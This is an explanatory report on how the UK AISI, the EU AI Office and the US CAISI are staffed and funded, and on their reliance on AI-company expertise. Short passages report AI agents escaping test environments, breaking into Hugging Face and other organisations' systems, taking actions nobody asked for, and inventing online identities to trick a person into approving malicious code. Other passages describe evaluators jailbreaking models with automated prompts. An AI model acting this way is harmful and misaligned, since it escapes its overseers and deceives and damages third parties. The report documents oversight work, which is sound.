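# Why AI regulators depend on industry expertise: staffing the UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the US CAISI

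## What the three bodies do, and why the expertise they need sits in AI companies

Governments that want to test or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need researchers and engineers who can design and run experiments on AI models and judge the results. Many of the people with recent experience of this work are at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three public bodies have had to take this into account when recruiting and negotiating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models with the developers' agreement, which they cannot compel. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European Union's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into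 many different products.

### Mandates and legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, they centred its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within that department. It has no power to demand anything from developers. It tests models before public release under voluntary agreements, according to a minister's October 2026 remarks in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It reports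 its findings to government and the companies, but does not approve or ban models.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also dates from 2023, when an executive order by President Biden created it as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* noted. By October 2026 it had a third name, which heads its official mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under the mandate, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody at a frontier developer or elsewhere in the federal government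 is legally required to listen to it. Its place in government has also become less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press, for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect that February. The office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, not a separate agency, and follows that department's annual management plan. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems.

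The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a graduated sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, such as harm to public security or democratic processes, it may evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

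Companies can be fined for not complying with these requests. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but the article puts both failures under the 3% cap.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask a company for source code, model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. If it finds an infringement at first sight, and the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, it may keep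 a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

So far the Office has used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. Some requests concerned model security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

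It is disputed how far the AI Act applies to models that are not yet on the market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before market entry, though not tests in real-world conditions. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts doubted that the Act applied, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, while a Commission official argued that it could apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the AI Office has no legal power over some unreleased models that AISI and CAISI can access by agreement.

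### What an evaluation involves

Evaluators turn a concern, such as whether a model would help someone attack a computer network, into tasks with a known difficulty and a scoring method. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the human experience they require. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years before, and that one model had completed a task that would require a person to have up to ten years' experience. Writing such a task requires a practising security specialist, or a laboratory scientist if the subject is biology or chemistry.

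This part of the work depends least on AI companies, because governments already employ people who know about weapons, disease and code-breaking. CAISI draws on them through the taskforce announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

The evaluators then have to run the model, often as an agent, which plans and carries out a long series of steps with software tools. This takes engineering skill, because an agent with badly built tools or too little computing time will score below its real ability and look safer than it is. An agent with too much freedom can do damage. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations, which the company attributed to misconfigured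 test environments. AISI also had trouble in the summer of 2026, when, The Indian Express reported, agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took actions nobody had asked for, and one invented online identities to get a human to approve malicious code on a live website. In its December 2025 report, AISI had said it saw no harmful spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested. The people who supervise these runs now need to know how to contain agents as well as measure what they can do.

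Testing safeguards calls for a different temperament. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get a model to give answers its developer has trained it to refuse. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot for anthrax instructions, being refused, then using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This work draws on machine-learning research and on a feel for how developers build their defences, which people acquire most easily by building defences themselves. The work is also getting harder. Across several generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general rather than for one question, rose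 from minutes to several hours.

Someone then has to interpret the results. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may record a success and miss a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to read every step. The record can be very long. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Software can sort through them, but a person still has to judge whether an odd step reflects a bug in the test, a misunderstanding or an attempt to cheat, and people get better at judging this as they see more models.

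### Why the skills gather in companies

Companies have the models first. Their staff can watch a system change during training and repeat an experiment on several versions of it, while an outside tester usually gets a nearly finished model. Under agreements that OpenAI made with four private evaluators in November 2026, the evaluators may receive model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented this as unusually deep access, but many of its own researchers have it routinely.

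Computing power has a similar effect. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in British public programmes, which is a lot for a testing body and enough for serious research. But its staff don't gain experience of training frontier models there, because AISI doesn't train them. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the government's AI plans require. The Federation is arguing for a new laboratory, so it has reason to stress the gap, but nothing in the three bodies' mandates contradicts its claim.

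Pay also draws people to AI companies. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, paid its leading researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to a tax filing that Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2018. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman is a competitor describing the very top of the market, and neither figure reflects an ordinary engineer's salary. But they show what a government has to compete with when it tries to hire one of the few dozen people who have led this kind of research.

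Developers pay employees in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to acquire them, as well as salary. Equity normally vests over several years, and an employee who leaves early gives up whatever has not yet vested. If the company's value rises, the unvested equity can become worth more than the salary, and a move to government then costs the employee far more than the difference in salary. Vested equity raises a separate problem because employees can keep it after they leave, and they then gain or lose money with their former employer.

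New researchers' first jobs follow the same pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, using a survey of universities in the United States and Canada, found that in 2011 new AI PhDs went to industry (40.9%) and academia (41.6%) in nearly equal numbers. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20.0% to academia. These figures cover the whole field, not just frontier models, end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and don't track later job changes. Still, a public body that hires at mid-career is mostly choosing among people who started in industry.

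Not everyone takes the job that pays the most. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, joined from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

### People, access and information

An evaluation body can depend on industry in three ways, which need different remedies.

A body depends on AI companies for people when it cannot do its work without staff who learned that work there. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Higher pay, training and recruitment from universities can reduce this dependence, though slowly.

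Regulators depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for expertise. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to reports the same month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October that he was confident testing would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A legal right of access would help AISI here, at least with companies within the law's reach, but hiring more people would not.

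Regulators also depend on companies for information and tools, which is easier to overlook. A tester with capable staff and a working model may still rely on the developer to explain how it trained the system, which safeguards were active and what its own tests found. The AI Act partly builds in this reliance by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. Fines for misleading answers give companies a reason to be truthful, but officials still have to know enough to notice what an answer leaves out. If a developer hosts the model under test, the test questions pass through its machines, which is presumably one reason the Commission wanted the power to have logging turned off. AISI has reduced its reliance on company software by building its own evaluation toolkit, Inspect, which it shares for free.

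The three bodies have different weaknesses. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but it has no authority. To use its power to demand source code, the AI Office needs staff who can read it.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The classic account is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler. He argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas the common view had been that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. Industries seek regulation because the state can give them things they cannot get alone, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors. A small industry with a lot at stake will organise and offer politicians votes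 and money, while each member of the public loses only a little and rarely finds it worth resisting.

AISI and CAISI do not grant licences or fix prices, so Stigler's account does not apply to them directly. For a body that only tests, capture would look more like a softened finding, an unpublished report or a question that nobody asks. Stigler's emphasis on politicians may be more useful here than suspicion of the staff. CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, a decision Transformer attributes to the administration. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that closer White House control could lead to findings being altered in deference to the technology industry. The careers of CAISI's scientists would not be the cause of such changes.

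The worry about staff from industry concerns three other routes of influence, one of which is a financial stake. An evaluator who still owns shares in a former employer may lose money if a bad test result delays one of its products. Disclosing the shares, selling them or withdrawing from particular cases can deal with this fairly well, because someone can check what shares an evaluator owns.

The hope of a future job is harder to police. It is part of the "revolving door", the movement of staff in both directions between a regulator and the firms it oversees. An official on a tour of duty, a limited period in government during a career spent mainly elsewhere, may avoid offending the companies most likely to hire them next. The same hope can also encourage thorough testing, since a tester who finds serious flaws shows a skill that developers pay for. Waiting periods before a new job reduce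 the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but they also make government less attractive to the specialists it is short of.

James Kwak described the remaining route in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), an essay on why American financial regulators had come to largely share bankers' view of the world. In his account, even regulators who gain nothing personally and believe they are serving the public lean towards the views of people they identify with, regard as having higher status, or know socially. The effect is difficult to prove, because an official who shares the industry's opinion may simply have heard a good argument.

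This sort of influence could easily develop in AI testing, because the field is small, its questions are technical, and testers and developers often trained in the same places. Yet AISI, which has many former company staff, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, but weaker evidence than it seems, because developers generally want to hear about such flaws. Davies says they "actually strengthen their system with us". Stronger evidence would be a finding that a developer did not want, such as that a model should not be released.

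The mandates also complicate any accusation of capture. CAISI's official tasks include serving as industry's main point of contact in government and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Under its founding decision, the AI Office must support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and the competitiveness of the European economy. An official at either body who helps a developer may be doing the job as written, so evidence of capture has to show that a judgement would have come out differently without the industry's influence.

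## UK AISI: hiring from AI companies on government pay

AISI began in 2023 as a British government taskforce, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. The heads of the companies whose models it now tests had a part in its origin. Rishi Sunak recalled to the New York Times that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told him at a 10 Downing Street meeting that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. His account appeared in a May 2026 profile, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished. Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

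Several of the people who built the UK AISI had worked in government. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had led the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's head of safety, entered the civil service through an internship and its graduate scheme, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the subject of UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), was a policy adviser in the technology department. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. This mix of backgrounds probably helped with recruitment, since a new body seeking exceptions from civil service rules needs officials who know how to get them.

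### How many people work there

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said on an older, undated web page that it had over 30 technical staff, the researchers and engineers who design and run tests. By August 2025 it was reporting about 90 technical staff in a workforce of around 250, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. A month later, *Director AISI*, the institute's advertisement for a new head, gave a total of approximately 200 staff, with over 100 in technical roles. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed AISI, also reported over 100 technical staff in its accounts for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026).

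| Date | Source | All staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, earlier | AI Security Institute | not given | over 30 |
| August 2025 | Transformer | around 250 | about 90 |
| May 2026 | New York Times, in The Star | roughly 100 | not given |
| June 2026 | AI Security Institute | approximately 200 | over 100 |
| July 2026 | DSIT | not given | over 100 |

The New York Times almost certainly counted only technical staff. AISI would not have grown from 100 employees in May to 200 in June, and 100 matches the number of researchers and engineers that AISI and its department were both reporting.

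AISI has not published an explanation for the drop in its stated total from 250 to 200 people. If both figures are right, the number of people in policy, operations and other non-technical work fell from about 160 to 100 or fewer within a year, while the technical teams grew. AISI may have moved or cut those posts. It may also have counted differently, because some of its people are on secondment (a loan from another employer) or consulting contracts, and a total can include or exclude them. Technical staff rose from a little over a third of the stated total to about half.

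Growth also seems to have slowed. AISI added about 60 technical staff between the undated page and August 2025, and perhaps only a dozen or two in the following year, although "over 100" is a minimum, so the rise could have been larger.

### Pay outside the usual scales

The British civil service pays people by grade and has a separate framework for digital, data and technology specialists. Technical jobs at the AI Security Institute (AISI) are outside that framework too. In *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 advertisement for people to attack the safeguards on AI models, the institute said this was because the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. It offered five levels of pay, each combining a base salary with what AISI calls a technical allowance, which is paid with the salary and can be spent as staff like.

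| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

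The allowance makes up roughly 40% to 50% of the total, and at level 7 it nearly doubles the base salary. It presumably lets the government pay a machine-learning researcher far more than a policy official without raising the base salary for everyone in the same grade. The drawback for staff is that the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary, so a researcher on £145,000 gets about £20,000 a year less in contributions than if it applied to the total. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 adds nothing to the pension.

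AISI can therefore pay its best researchers more than it pays its director. It advertised the director's job at £100,000 to £162,500. A director who started at the bottom of that range would earn less than a level 5 engineer, but would get a larger pension contribution.

### The gap with company pay

The top salary for staff below the senior leadership was £145,000, or about $195,000 at the exchange rate the New York Times used. The newspaper reported that many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, but it gave no individual offers and did not specify whether the sums were for one year or several. A $2 million package would be about ten times AISI's top salary if it were paid every year, but about two and a half times, or $500,000 a year, if it consisted mainly of shares that vest over four years.

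Transformer estimates that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. A researcher who turns down $1 million a year, the bottom of that range, for AISI's top salary gives up about $805,000 a year, or $1.6 million over a two-year stay. The gap would be about $900,000 a year on base salary alone, so the allowance narrows it by roughly a tenth. Most recruits earn less than the top salary. A new researcher at the bottom of level 3 earns £65,000 (about $87,000).

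AISI still can't match company pay, and no plausible allowance would change that. Its pay scale lets someone who already wants the job afford to live in London. It probably makes more difference to recruits from universities, for whom £85,000 or £105,000 may well be a pay rise, than to anyone with an offer from OpenAI.

The stories of people turning down millions also come only from those who accepted AISI's terms. AISI has not published how many people decline its offers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pay gap drives away a few of the candidates it wants or most of them.

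### Nationality and the speed of hiring

Most British civil service jobs are open only to certain nationalities, mainly British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. AISI applies those rules to its policy and operations staff, but it can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor a visa, according to its *Careers* page. Xander Davies, the head of its red team, is American. Transformer counted this openness to other nationalities among the likely reasons AISI had built up its staff faster than the EU AI Office, which can recruit only EU citizens.

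Security vetting limits the benefits of this openness. AISI warns applicants that the two middle levels of British clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest usually requires ten. A specialist who moves from San Francisco can start work with only a basic check but may have to wait years to see classified material. Not every job needs clearance, though the red-team advertisement expressed a strong preference for people eligible for the first of the middle levels, the counter-terrorist check. AISI works closely with the intelligence agencies, but it may have to withhold information about threats from the outsiders who know most about frontier models.

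Hogarth attributes the speed to AISI's design. He told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy so that it could act like one of the "great startups within government". Its hiring process shows some of this freedom. A technical applicant sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and has two to four interviews, the last with the leadership. Even for non-technical jobs, where civil service requirements apply, AISI does not insist on the rigid answer formats that government interviewers often expect. AISI hasn't published how long hiring takes, so the evidence that it is quick is the growth in staff.

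Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, told Transformer about another difference between AISI and the AI Office. Many of AISI's staff may work entirely on advanced models, and they have no regulation to enforce. Uuk was criticising the AI Office's lack of ambition, but his remark also suggests why AISI's jobs may be easier to fill. AISI's lack of powers weakens it in dealing with developers, but may help it hire their staff, because researchers who join can expect to do research with little of the legal procedure that comes with the power to fine a company.

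### Researchers who recruit other researchers

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's best-known scientific recruit, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and had never worked for a government. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he joined partly because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced. He said people often asked him about his decision because they were considering something similar, and the institute published his answer on its website for other technical people.

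A senior researcher can recruit in ways that a personnel department cannot. Candidates who know his work can judge whether they would learn from him, and they can ask him whether the job involves real research. He also knows who is good and who might want to change jobs. Irving was still recruiting when he left. In *Reflections on AISI*, his essay about his time at the institute, he urged people who could fill a research director's job to get in touch, promised to keep advising the institute, and described himself as "eager to pitch interested folk". He stressed how directly research there turns into policy and how much access its researchers have to senior officials.

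The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, a June 2026 advertisement for a scientific head, asked for someone with a significant body of original work on frontier AI who could attract "world-class researchers and engineers". AISI has not published how many people it has recruited through personal contacts. Recruiting this way also makes it harder for AISI to be as independent as it wants to be, because the people a former DeepMind team leader knows best are likely to be from DeepMind, OpenAI and the universities that supply them.

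AISI offers recruits some things that companies cannot easily match, including pre-release access to models from several developers. An employee of one company normally sees only that company's unreleased work. AISI also promises chances to publish and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. But its access to models depends on the developers' consent, and if they withdrew it, AISI would lose one of its main attractions for recruits.

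Some staff told the New York Times that they thought of their work as a "tour of duty", which makes the pay cut easier to accept. Someone who gives up $800,000 a year for two years makes a large but temporary sacrifice, and may return to industry knowing several companies' models and how government officials think. The institute, however, must keep replacing people just as they become most useful, and some of its testers expect to apply for jobs at the companies they test.

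### Where the staff come from

AISI and journalists have described where its staff came from but have never given numbers. The New York Times listed intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI wrote on its *About* page that its technical staff had experience in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and that its policy, operations and strategy staff came from Downing Street, national security, start-ups and large companies. It told applicants to its red team that they would work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

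These descriptions are imprecise. "Experience from" a laboratory could mean ten years as a team leader or a summer as an intern, and someone who went from Oxford to DeepMind to AISI belongs in two categories. A "tech company" may not be a frontier developer. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's home page said that its staff included "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". The institute had used the same words when it had just over 30 technical staff. The phrase evidently refers to a few prominent people and does not show where the next 70 came from.

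The leaders' careers are easier to trace. Irving and Jade Leung, the former chief technology officer, both worked at OpenAI, and Irving then moved to DeepMind before joining the institute. Its directors have come from the civil service, from GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and, most recently, from a career in technology start-ups and government advice. AISI has therefore relied on AI companies mainly for scientific leadership, while officials have stayed in charge of policy, security and relations with ministers.

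This division may partly protect the institute's independence, since a former company researcher who softened a finding would still have colleagues with no ties to the industry. It does not help much if those colleagues cannot follow the technical argument. To judge the risk properly, an outsider would need to know how many technical staff worked for a developer that AISI tests, how recently, and how many still hold shares in it. AISI has not published any of this, or how many people are on secondment and who pays them. Secondments matter because a secondee normally expects to return to the original employer.

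The wider government has adopted some of the same methods. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 accounts that it had created a function to bring leading AI specialists into government, alongside a programme for exchanging experts with outside organisations. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to exchange staff between AISI and CAISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Such an exchange gives each body experienced testers without taking them from a company, but it doesn't increase the total number working for the two governments.

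### Who has left, and after how long

AISI has not published a turnover rate or an average length of stay. The available evidence is a series of announcements about senior people, who are not typical of its staff.

Rajkumar was the first founder known to have left, in August 2024, after two years as a government adviser and less than a year after the summit he had helped to organise. In 2025 Ilott was promoted from director to the department's interim director general for AI, with AISI among his responsibilities. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director that autumn and stayed for about a year.

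Several of the scientists then left within a short time. AISI still named Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but by November its careers page called him its former chief scientist and Professor Yarin Gal a former research director. Based on the dates of the institute's founding and of his own essay, Irving must have stayed between one and three years. Leung, who had helped to establish AISI, gave up her full-time work at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Since August 2025 she had divided her time between advising the prime minister on AI and serving as the institute's chief technology officer.

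Staff also move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the EU AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people went the other way in 2025, according to Transformer, which cited public LinkedIn posts.

None of the departing leaders whose next job is mentioned in these accounts went to a frontier developer. That is mildly reassuring about the revolving door, but it covers only a handful of people, most of them at an age and rank where other public posts were available. The researchers who run the tests are younger, more numerous and more attractive to companies, and AISI has not published where they go. It could answer much of the question without identifying anyone if it published an annual count of joiners and leavers, with the type of employer they came from or went to.

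In its advertisement for a permanent director, AISI said it expected the appointee to stay at least three years, though the contract does not require it. Three years is longer than either Ilott or Beaumont served after the institute's launch.

### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT that month. A minister, Ruth Anderson, told the House of Lords that AISI had moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in a debate covered by Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, feared that the reorganisation would take twelve months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked for assurances that the institute would not lose momentum. Anderson answered that AI would now have a dedicated minister attending cabinet, which addressed political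 attention but not the disruption Tarassenko had asked about.

The institute got a permanent director in August. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and played a key part in setting up the institute, replaced Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell, who had been at the institute from the start and had previously led its research and evaluation teams, became chief strategy officer, although UKTN presented both men as joining from outside.

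The appointments differ from the plan AISI had advertised two months earlier, which was to have two equal leaders, a director for policy, security and operations and a chief research officer for the science. AISI does not appear to have announced a chief research officer. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written in November, describes its two signatories as the institute's directors. Both know the institute well, but neither has the record of original AI research that the advertisement required. With Irving and Gal gone and Leung part-time, AISI has fewer of the well-known scientists who used to attract others.

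The move has brought the institute closer to power. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham quoted the institute's letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, including its warning that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. For recruits who want their research to influence decisions, seeing the prime minister quote the institute is a stronger draw than pay. This closeness also makes AISI more dependent on the interest of whoever is prime minister.

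The reorganisation had no visible effect on pay or hiring rules in its first months. In the September advertisement, AISI offered the same £145,000 maximum that the New York Times had reported in May, remained outside the government's technology pay framework and still considered applicants of any nationality. By November, however, its careers page listed no technical vacancies, only an opening for an engineer to look after its office technology. AISI may have just finished a round of hiring, or it may be waiting for the extra £120 million that, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised it in October.

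## US CAISI: staff, budget and the gap with the UK

CAISI looks for many of the same dangers as AISI, mainly cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but it has far less money and fewer people. Its position in the US government became less secure in 2026. In June officials told it to stop publishing its reports, and by the autumn some of its staff were answering to the White House.

### Three years at $10 million

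Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

CAISI took on more duties without a budget increase. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI, gave it seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. They range from security research and national security testing to studying AI competition between countries. The plan is advisory, so it did not require anyone to fund this work.

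CAISI also had a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The loan predates the Action Plan and had the narrower purpose of building evaluation tools and testing models so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to have a bigger budget, counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding because the work overlaps with its current tasks. Adding half of the loan to the $10 million from Congress gives $15 million for fiscal 2026.

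That extra $5 million a year stopped when the fiscal year ended. In November 2026, the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISI's allocation was $10 million a year.

The administration could increase CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories' core work. IFP estimates that roughly 70% of it is flexible and says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over how to divide it. CAISI's $10 million equals less than 1% of that account, so its small budget reflects the priorities of NIST and the Commerce Department as well as Congress.

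### How the two budgets compare

AP put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. A few months earlier, Transformer had reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ because AP used a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer used $15 million. Both imply an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

Official figures support them. DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for the year to March 2026. In October 2025, DSIT's research plans to 2030 set aside £60 million for each of the four years after that. At the exchange rate the New York Times used in May 2026, about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is $88 million and £60 million is $80 million. The table shows how many times larger AISI's budget is than CAISI's for each combination of figures.

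| | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| AISI at £60 million (about $80 million) | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |
| AISI at £66 million (about $88 million) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |

AP's eight-to-one ratio compares £60 million with $10 million, the annual figures when it published in November. Transformer's ratio compares £66 million, the figure for the previous British financial year, with $15 million, the figure for American fiscal 2026. AP's ratio is the better current estimate because the loan has finished.

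The British figures are plans, and DSIT warned that actual spending might differ. It described the £60 million as enough to maintain AISI's current operations. The extra £120 million that the British government promised in October 2026 should widen the gap, though the annual effect depends on the period the money covers.

The New York Times wrote that £360 million of government money, about $480 million, backed AISI, and in the same sentence that CAISI would receive about $10 million "this year". Dividing one by the other gives 48 to one, six times the real ratio. The newspaper did not specify the period for the £360 million, but it must cover several years, because at £60 million a year it would last for six. DSIT's allocations from April 2025 to March 2030 add up to £306 million, so the £360 million presumably includes earlier money or money from other budgets.

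The comparison also depends on whether it adjusts for the size of the two countries. The US government spends far more than the British government, and IFP calculated that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the US devoted the same share of its budget to AI testing as the UK does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

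### What the money pays for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spends its allocation on both its own researchers and outside research. It put its grant funding at more than £15 million. One programme, announced by the UK government in March 2025, offered £5 million for work on preventing misuse of AI and protecting critical systems. Another, the Alignment Project, offers researchers up to £1 million each for work on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government.

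Technical staff may account for only about a fifth of AISI's £60 million budget. If the 100 or so of them earned an average of £105,000, the bottom of AISI's middle pay level, they would cost about £12 million a year with pension contributions. The rest of the budget would cover other staff, contractors, grants, software and computing.

AISI has more resources than its budget shows, because at least some of its computing comes from public programmes outside that budget, such as the AI Research Resource, which DSIT lists under a different heading. CAISI's $10 million also excludes the specialists that other agencies supply in areas such as weapons and disease.

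CAISI has much less money left after salaries than AISI does, and a grant programme like AISI's would use up CAISI's whole budget. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary and the rest is benefits and NIST's running costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

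IFP also costed two larger versions of CAISI. For $26 million a year, CAISI could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write simple standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. For $84 million, it could carry out everything in the Action Plan. The biggest item would be $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, followed by $13.7 million for running tests and tracking developments in AI. Computing would equal 8% of staff and overhead costs.

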